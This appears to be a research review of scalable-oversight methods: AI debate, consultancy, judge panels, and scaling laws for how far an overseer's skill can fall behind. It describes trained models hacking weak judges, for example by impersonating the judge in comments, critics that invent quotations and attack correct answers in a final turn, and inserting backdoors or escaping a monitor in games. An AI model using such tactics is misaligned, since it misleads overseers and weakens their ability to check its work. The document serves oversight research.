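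Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that does not depend on how often the AI happens to be right. They ask how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their *agent score difference* is

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the AI argues for that one in a separate run. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything the AI says gives 1 in both runs, so the difference is zero, however accurate the AI usually is.

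They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the debaters were other models, some with a calculator that the judge lacked. To avoid infinite values, they used a related score with a maximum of 2.

| Method | Advantage to truth |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

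The ranges cover different numbers of turns and different speaking orders. Debate's lead over the unaided judge is modest. The scores correspond to an average probability of about 85% on the right answer with debate and 81% without it. Consultancy did much worse than a single argument that the judge could not question, so questioning the AI seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

The benchmark tests one small judge on fairly easy problems, and a calculator represents only a narrow kind of superior ability. The benchmark also assumes that models can imitate a dishonest AI when asked. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own experiment, because developers had trained the debating models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers.

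### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps with an ability gap. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The researchers checked that solution against hidden tests or answers.

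In this version of debate, one copy of the stronger model, the *proposer*, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the *critic*, decided whether to agree. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Debate was compared with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic. Neither method required a model to defend an answer it considered wrong, so consultancy was a stronger baseline than in most earlier experiments.

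Elasky and colleagues scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.42 out of 1, because it never identifies a wrong solution. The last column below gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in hundredths.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone: debater / judge | Gain from debate |
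|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs and had no detectable effect on the other two. The size of the gap in problem-solving does not explain this. The first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap, but debate helped only the Qwen pair.

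According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Suppose a critic tells the manager that Repair A fails when a customer makes two identical purchases in one minute. She benefits if she tries that case, but not if she merely notes that the two AIs disagree.

In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising right solutions, so it could add little help. The gpt-oss judge also checked solutions less often when it had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of them without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The judges in the successful pairs checked the solution in at least 78% of cases under every method.

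Most of the benefit came from a single critique. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from its score after a full debate, and in the successful pairs it gave the same verdict on 94–99% of problems. In the programming tests, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not reliably improve on one consultant, and it made the smallest judge worse. A second opinion helped only when it assessed the solution rather than defending another one. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment did not cover.

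Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. Across the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges who saw the critic's view came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they were largely relying on its judgment.

This also explains why debate helps less as the judge improves. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the debaters' own model, consultancy improved from 0.69 to about 0.80, while debate stayed near 0.84. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3. A simpler judge prompt also halved the original 14-point gain, to 7.3 points.

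Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment does not show whether either condition is enough by itself. The critic could also agree with the proposer, and nobody instructed it to mislead the judge. A dishonest critic would mislead a judge who adopts its verdicts. Finally, these tasks have well-defined correct answers, unlike the question of which repair will serve the company better over the next year.

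Some judges may find it easier to follow AIs that try to agree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs work through their differences step by step and show the judge what they settle on. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8% in two stronger groups. The result comes from one pair of AIs and depends on them cooperating honestly. A judge who relies on their agreement has little protection if they share an error or collude.

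### Judges who already have an opinion

People often start with their own view. Carro and colleagues tested this with claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. In one example, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to prefer the false statement.

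Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. Participants recruited online answered before and after reading one debate, and could not look anything up. The five human experiments produced 507 judgments, but the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% mentioned earlier comes from 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. In consultancy, the number of right answers fell from 41 out of 80 to 39. Average confidence rose in both groups, but more in consultancy, from 57% to 73%.

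The size of debate's advantage is uncertain. The people who read debates started with more wrong answers, so they had more to correct. Their final score was 57.6%, compared with 48.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People who began with the wrong general belief improved from 9 right answers to 20 out of 45, so most were still wrong. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing.

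Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had earlier run a larger experiment on claims about COVID-19. Thirty-four people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics completed a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o made the arguments and could cite sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

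Debate raised accuracy by roughly 7 points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among people with mainstream views but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so general scepticism was a poor predictor of whether someone would misjudge a particular claim.

The two studies agree on how debate helped. The shares below follow from their published results.

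| | Right answers abandoned: consultancy / debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology claims (2026) | 44% / 11% | 41% / 35% |
| COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream views (2025) | 36% / 13% | 42% / 43% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was that it rarely talked people out of a right answer. It was no better at correcting people who were wrong. In the COVID-19 study, when a consultant argued against someone who was right, that person switched to the wrong answer about half the time. In a debate, they would also have heard the case for keeping their answer. Sceptics were an exception and changed their minds in similar ways under both methods.

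*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in ordinary conversations with one AI. When people were unsure of their answer, the AI persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as truths. It was less able to persuade them of a falsehood when they were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

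Consultancy would look better if the consultant were usually right. In the COVID-19 study, people gave the right answer 84% of the time after hearing a consultant argue for it, and 37% of the time after hearing one argue against it. If those rates held, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would make people more accurate than debate did. But they would still believe the consultant 63% of the time when it was wrong, a problem the agent score difference is meant to reveal.

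Neither experiment involves purely a lack of evidence or purely a lack of ability. Nobody hid a document from the participants in the 2026 study, but many of them lacked relevant facts, some of which the debate could supply. For example, the honest debater in the supersonic case mentioned that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The questions did not require long chains of reasoning, so the study shows little about whether people could follow an argument beyond their ability.

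The improvement is also a little surprising, because participants could not check anything the debaters said. In theory, a listener learns nothing from two opposed advisers who argue optimally if she cannot check what they say. Participants may have recognised some of the true claims, or Claude may have been less convincing when it argued for a falsehood, an advantage that a model better at lying could remove.

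### Model judges with opinions

Carro and colleagues also tried language models as judges of the same debates, with mixed results. Most models already knew most of the answers without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
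| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the collapse of Gemma-3-4B are statistically reliable. In other runs, the researchers told the judges to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. Debate then improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4. Judges told to hold a false belief may simply have been following instructions, so these runs are weak evidence of how people change their minds.

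Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. That would explain why model judges gained so much from the hidden-story debates and so little here, but not why Rahman and colleagues found that model judges did better with detailed human personas. Those judges reached 78.5% accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, compared with 69.8% for models without personas and 70.1% for people.

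Most of these judges were also close to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability. They score lower on standard tests but knew most of the relevant facts. The human judges were presumably much further behind, though people and language models differ in many other ways.

### Juries

A group may do better than a single judge if its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident people's answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people.

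Most of that improvement probably came from the debate rather than the vote. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. A vote therefore adds a few points when the debate has moved most people to the right answer, but lowers accuracy further when it has misled most of them.

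Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, small groups of people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed the question with two language models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

For model judges, it mattered whether the jury was made up of copies of the same model. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right. Without a required consensus, a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time, but a judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time when the other two were both wrong. In the latter case, the copies had no independent source of correct information to fall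 back on.

Panels of seven judges drawn from several models did better, with discussion raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the experiment does not show whether the variety of models or of personas was responsible. Increasing panel size from three to seven did not reliably improve final accuracy. Carro and colleagues did not test voting among different models, and their debaters always argued for assigned statements. A debater that could choose its own false claim might look for one that the whole panel would misjudge.

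## What happens when strong models are trained to convince a weaker judge?

The AI debaters described so far were prompted to argue, and winning or losing did not change them. Training makes a model more likely to repeat what scored well, so if the judge overrates some habit, the model shows it more often, even if it first appeared by accident.

Suppose 1% of a model's solutions end with a confident sentence that the judge tends to believe, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that ending by 1.1. About 54% of solutions would end this way after 50 rounds, and over 99% after 100. Someone who tested the judge before training would have seen the problem in only one solution out of a hundred.

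A model trained to convince a weaker judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking. The usual sign is that reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. Accuracy often rises at first, because solving the problem is one way to convince the judge, but later gains in reward come increasingly from the judge's errors. Many judges are also lenient to begin with. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best judges were wrong answers they accepted.

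In an encouraging early experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about QuALITY stories, and the judge became about 4 percentage points more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so training could improve its arguments but not its choice of answer. Experiments in 2026 let the model write its own answer, then measured whether training made that answer better.

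### Adding a critic to training

The largest of these is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model replaces the human evaluator. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems. The stronger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

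The stronger model played both the proposer and the critic. Each round of debate went as follows:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reasons privately, then writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

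The baseline had no critic. In a third condition, an answer checker that used the true answers replaced the judge in training, to show what training could achieve with a reliable reward. In the other two conditions, the researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

To measure the judge's quality, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

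$$\frac{ac - bd}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+d)(b+c)}}$$

Here the judge accepts $a$ right solutions and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ wrong solutions and $d$ right ones. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.58. If training teaches the proposer to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 74 of the right ones and 22 of the wrong ones. The proposer's average reward then rises from 0.80 to 0.96, although its solutions are no better, and the judge's score falls to 0.24.

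That pattern appeared in the baseline. Reward rose throughout, the judge's score fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
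| True answers | 77.3% |

The *share of the gap recovered* is the distance that debate covers between the weak baseline and the strong reference result. With unrounded figures, it is

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The large percentage represents a small improvement of about two more correct answers per hundred. It also depends on a single training run with true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the percentage would be 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The comparison between the other two conditions is more reliable because it uses three baseline runs and four runs with a critic. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

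The lack of a later decline matters more in practice. To stop at the peak, a developer needs to know when accuracy starts to fall, which requires the true answers. Without them, she would probably train the baseline for too long and see only a rising reward. However, debate also learned more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training may partly explain the delay in judge hacking, though it does not obviously explain the higher peak.

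In the baseline, the proposer learned a crude hack, inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards from the judge also carried over to new problems better than rewards from true answers did. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because one trick can fool the judge on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some.

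### Why the critic had a word limit

In preliminary runs with no limit on the critique, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to moving second, because the critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

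The main runs therefore penalised the critic for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words, but did not limit its private reasoning. All three limits gave similar results. With 150 words the critic became more aggressive, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training without some restriction of this kind.

A word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a real error. If a mistake in a proof takes 300 words to demonstrate, a critic with 150 can only assert that it exists, and the judge cannot tell whether the assertion is true. A separate experiment showed how hard it is to get a correct objection accepted. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest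 that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

The limit did not make the critic honest either. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward came only from rejections, and it later almost never conceded. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic, because developers would deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, but were disappointed that it used capital letters and called flaws "catastrophic".

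Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The baseline hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further, bringing the proposer close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The reply did not help with the normal judge, which was already working well.

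The arguments were still poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations. Yet the rebuttal seemed to make the weakened judge focus more on the mathematics. Even without a more capable judge, another round may help the judge use the debaters' information, provided they keep pointing it to something it can check.

Training also overrode instructions to mislead. A proposer told to give wrong answers started with much lower accuracy than a normal proposer, and sometimes wrote in its solution that the answer was supposed to be wrong. With training, its accuracy peaked at about the same level as a normal proposer's, since solving the problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a learned tendency.

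### Critics that defeat correct answers

In a smaller experiment, the proposer became more accurate, but the judge was also badly misled. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose in every condition. With a critic, it ended up between the accuracies in the judge-only and true-answer conditions, as the researchers had expected.

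But in the version with a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, increasingly rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It had also learned what Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab", in which it agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, took longer to start rejecting correct solutions and did so less often.

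A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, because it learns from differences in reward. The judge only has to favour right solutions over wrong ones on average. Suppose a persuasive critic leads the judge to accept only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution still earns 0.15 more on average than a wrong one, so training still favours it. If the proposer has instead hacked the judge, so that it accepts 95% of right solutions and 93% of wrong ones, the advantage is only 0.02. If the critic wins every debate, all solutions earn zero and the proposer learns nothing, which could be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

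Wells and colleagues caution against reading much into the improvement, because they show one random seed per condition and put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. A misled judge would also do harm if people used its verdicts directly. For example, a manager who consults such a debate about Repair A would learn to distrust a repair that works.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

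Training is expensive, so some researchers imitate it by generating many outputs and keeping the one that scores best. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) applies this *best-of-N* selection to both sides of a debate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker model read the arguments about each solution and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

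The researchers could then calculate how the debate would go under more or less selection without generating anything new. If the judge ranks 50 solutions from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), the chance that the best of $n$ random draws is the solution with rank $r$ is

$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n$$

The top-ranked solution has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. With ten draws, the selected solution has an 89% chance of coming from the top ten. The critic selects critiques the same way, but favours those that lower the judge's confidence.

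The 28 questions covered programming, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean. Without a critic, more selection on the programming questions made the judge more confident in the chosen solutions, but those solutions became less accurate. On the puzzles, more selection improved accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on programming and Lean. Adding a rebuttal round further improved accuracy on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on Lean.

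Selecting the best of ten critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy compared with using an ordinary critic that followed its prompt. Selection helped on some programming questions, where a better critique could identify a specific input on which the program failed, but it hurt on at least one question where even the best critique could not identify one.

The winning critiques were not always sound. Arcadia Alignment includes one that reduced the judge's confidence in a faulty program to zero. The program calculates the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a line, starting from the middle, the program gives 6 and the critique gives 4, but the correct answer is 5. The judge reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, and selecting critiques by verdict would reward this one as much as a correct one.

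The three experiments differ in several ways that could account for their results.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, puzzles, Lean |
| Method | Training | Training | Best of up to 20 |
| Length of critique | 50–150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
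| Effect of a critic on judge hacking | Proposer's hacking largely prevented | Critic hacked the judge | Proposer's hacking reduced on two tasks |
| Effect of a critic on accuracy | Higher peak, no later fall | Higher with the weak judge | Generally higher |

The word limit is the most plausible reason the critic did less damage in the DeepMind runs than in those of Wells and colleagues. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, and the DeepMind critic also took over when it had no limit. The strength of the judge probably matters too, because the DeepMind critic invented quotations when the judge was weaker. Another difference, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that Qwen3 could already solve most of its problems, so it had less to gain from learning mathematics. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

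Results conflict on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary DeepMind runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer gave results no better than the baseline, but Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic was usually enough. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N, which selects only from what a model already writes and treats each question separately, so it cannot discover a trick that works on every question, like the impersonation that took over the DeepMind baseline. Over thousands of training examples, a proposer might learn to get past a fixed critic just as it learns to get past a fixed judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method may not have pushed the proposer hard enough to need a better critic.

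### Systematic errors and juries

Asking a judge the same question several times, as Kenton and colleagues did, removes some random error but not the mistakes that the judge makes every time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a person as a function that turns each question into a set of probabilities over answers. An oversight method can query this function any number of times but receives only the answers. Asking more people and taking a majority vote helps only on questions that most of them answer correctly.

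A debater trained against a judge will look for questions that people usually get wrong. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a judge's systematic errors could therefore let dishonest debaters win. In a *recursive* protocol, which repeatedly splits claims into smaller ones, a debater can steer towards a claim that the judge misjudges. In Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, the important measure is how well the judge does on the worst claim a debater can reach, rather than on an average one. Voudouris and colleagues propose juries as a possible remedy.

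The dispute over 1,024 charges shows why a jury might work. A liar who knows which ten entries the manager misreads can win every time. Suppose instead that three managers each misread ten entries, chosen independently and at random, and the majority decides. The liar then needs an entry that at least two of them misread, and the chance that one exists is about one in four. With seven managers, the liar needs an entry that at least four of them misread, and the chance falls to roughly 1 in 3,000. But if all seven misread even one entry in the same way, the liar can use that entry to win every time.

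Language models often do share their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors that were all copies of one small Qwen3 model, and of 0.66 to 0.71 for the more capable MiniMax models. For $n$ jurors with correlation $\rho$, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent jurors is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

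Seven jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 to about 1.35. Combining models from different companies did not make their errors independent, at least when all the models had the same prompt. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how varied a jury should be, whether its members should confer and whether it should mix people with AIs. The jury experiments described earlier tested some of these choices, but only with untrained debaters.

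### How persuasive AI is to people

The training experiments used model judges, so they do not show how easily a trained AI could exploit a person. Wen and colleagues' experiment used people, but its evaluators read the work of one AI at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasive skill. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The table shows how much more each group of persuaders moved opinions than an unrelated chat did.

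| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 318 estimates of individual humans' persuasiveness exceeded the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers.

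Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the human debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached debaters matched it almost exactly. These limits cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

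The number of claims a persuader made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied. The persuasive effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this fading would not protect a judge whose verdict is immediately used as a training reward.

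These results do not show that a person hearing two opposed AIs would be misled. Each participant heard from only one persuader, and a policy proposal has no correct answer, so the change in opinion can't be scored for accuracy. If the same model argues both sides of a debate, both sides are equally fast and skilled, and each can challenge the other's false claims. In the experiments on scientific and COVID-19 claims, people became more accurate after hearing two AIs.

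The results suggest that a judge should not expect to notice false claims unaided, and that debates should limit how much each side can write. Equal limits may still favour the liar. If a false claim takes 20 words to make and 60 to refute, and each side has 150 words, a liar can make seven false claims and an honest opponent can refute only two of them. The judge would have to treat one clear refutation as a reason to reject the whole case, as Irving and colleagues' rules require, instead of counting the five claims that went unanswered. Hackenburg and colleagues' AIs were only prompted to persuade with information. An AI trained on thousands of human verdicts could learn which false claims people rarely question and which refutations they often ignore.

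## How far can an overseer's skill fall behind?

A manager who can follow a slightly stronger adviser may be lost with a much stronger one. To find out where supervision breaks down, researchers need to measure how far apart the two are, and some have borrowed a measure from chess. The *Elo* system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference. A player rated $d$ points below an opponent has an expected score of

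$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 200 points, $10^{0.5}$ is about 3.16, so the weaker player can expect 1/4.16, or 24%. With a gap of 400 points, the expected score is 1/11, or 9%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten, so a gap of 800 leaves about 1%.

However, an overseer does not have to beat the AI at its own task, as the manager's test payments showed. How far the overseer can fall behind in general ability depends on how much that gap carries over to overseeing, which may differ from one job to another.

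### Rating models as overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side tries to get something past the other. Each model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each, fitted to the observed win rates. As a proxy for general ability, the researchers compared these ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

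The researchers expected skill at any game to go through three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model would be unable to play at all. Above it, skill would rise in a straight line until the model played so well that more ability added nothing. They tested this on a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can always leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 is certain to win, so a model that has worked this out cannot improve further. The models' ratings roughly followed the expected pattern.

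They then fitted lines to four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | The overseer's job | Who gained more from general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | A reviewer must spot sabotage in a program | AI | 10.0% |
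| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

In the backdoor game, the attacking model altered one of 225 Python programs. The altered program had to pass its original tests, give a wrong output on one input the attacker chose, and get past the reviewer. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors of strong models were no harder to spot than those of weak ones.

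The wargame was a role-play lasting five simulated months. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated events and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped. Stronger models were hardly better at escaping, perhaps because all the models tried similar strategies. To succeed, the AI also had to persuade the narrator, which is very different from escaping a real computer system.

### Why debate did best

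Debate's 51.7% looks far better than the other results mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. It is only about 3% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. A player who acts at random almost never wins the other games, so a 10% success rate in one of them could reflect more skill than 51.7% in debate. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between language models, summarises the four results as success rates below 52%, which hides how low three of them are.

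Debate did have one advantage. On three of their four sets of questions, Engels and colleagues found that the debaters' rating stayed flat as their general ability rose, while the judge's rating improved. When both debaters get stronger together, one lies better but the other also rebuts better. On the fourth set, neither role improved much.

In the study's debates, making the judge weaker reduced oversight success more than making the debaters stronger did, so the size of the capability gap is not the only thing that matters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites the study for the finding that oversight success falls as the gap grows, which is a fair summary of the overall trend.

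### Overseeing in small steps

An overseer could supervise a slightly stronger AI and, once she trusts it, have it supervise an even stronger one, rather than supervising a much stronger AI directly. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. The success rates in the table already use the best number of steps for each game.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let $D$ be the total gap, $n$ the number of equal steps, and $A$ the overseer's advantage, in rating points, over an AI of the same general ability. The chance of success is then

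$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - A)/400}}\right)^n$$

For a total gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Steps | No advantage ($A = 0$) | Advantage of 600 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 64.6% |

If the game gives the overseer no advantage, each extra step only adds another chance to fail. If the game strongly favours her, smaller steps greatly improve the overall chance of success at first, but too many lower it again. A chain of steps therefore cannot fix a kind of oversight that would fail even if the overseer and the system were equally capable. In the backdoor game, where attackers gain more from general ability than reviewers do, two steps were best over a limited range of capability gaps. Beyond that range, a single step was best, and the chance of success was low.

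Even the best figure in the table means failure in about one case in three. Developers would also have to repeat the process with later systems. If each chain failed only 1% of the time, the chance of 69 chains all succeeding would be just under 50%.

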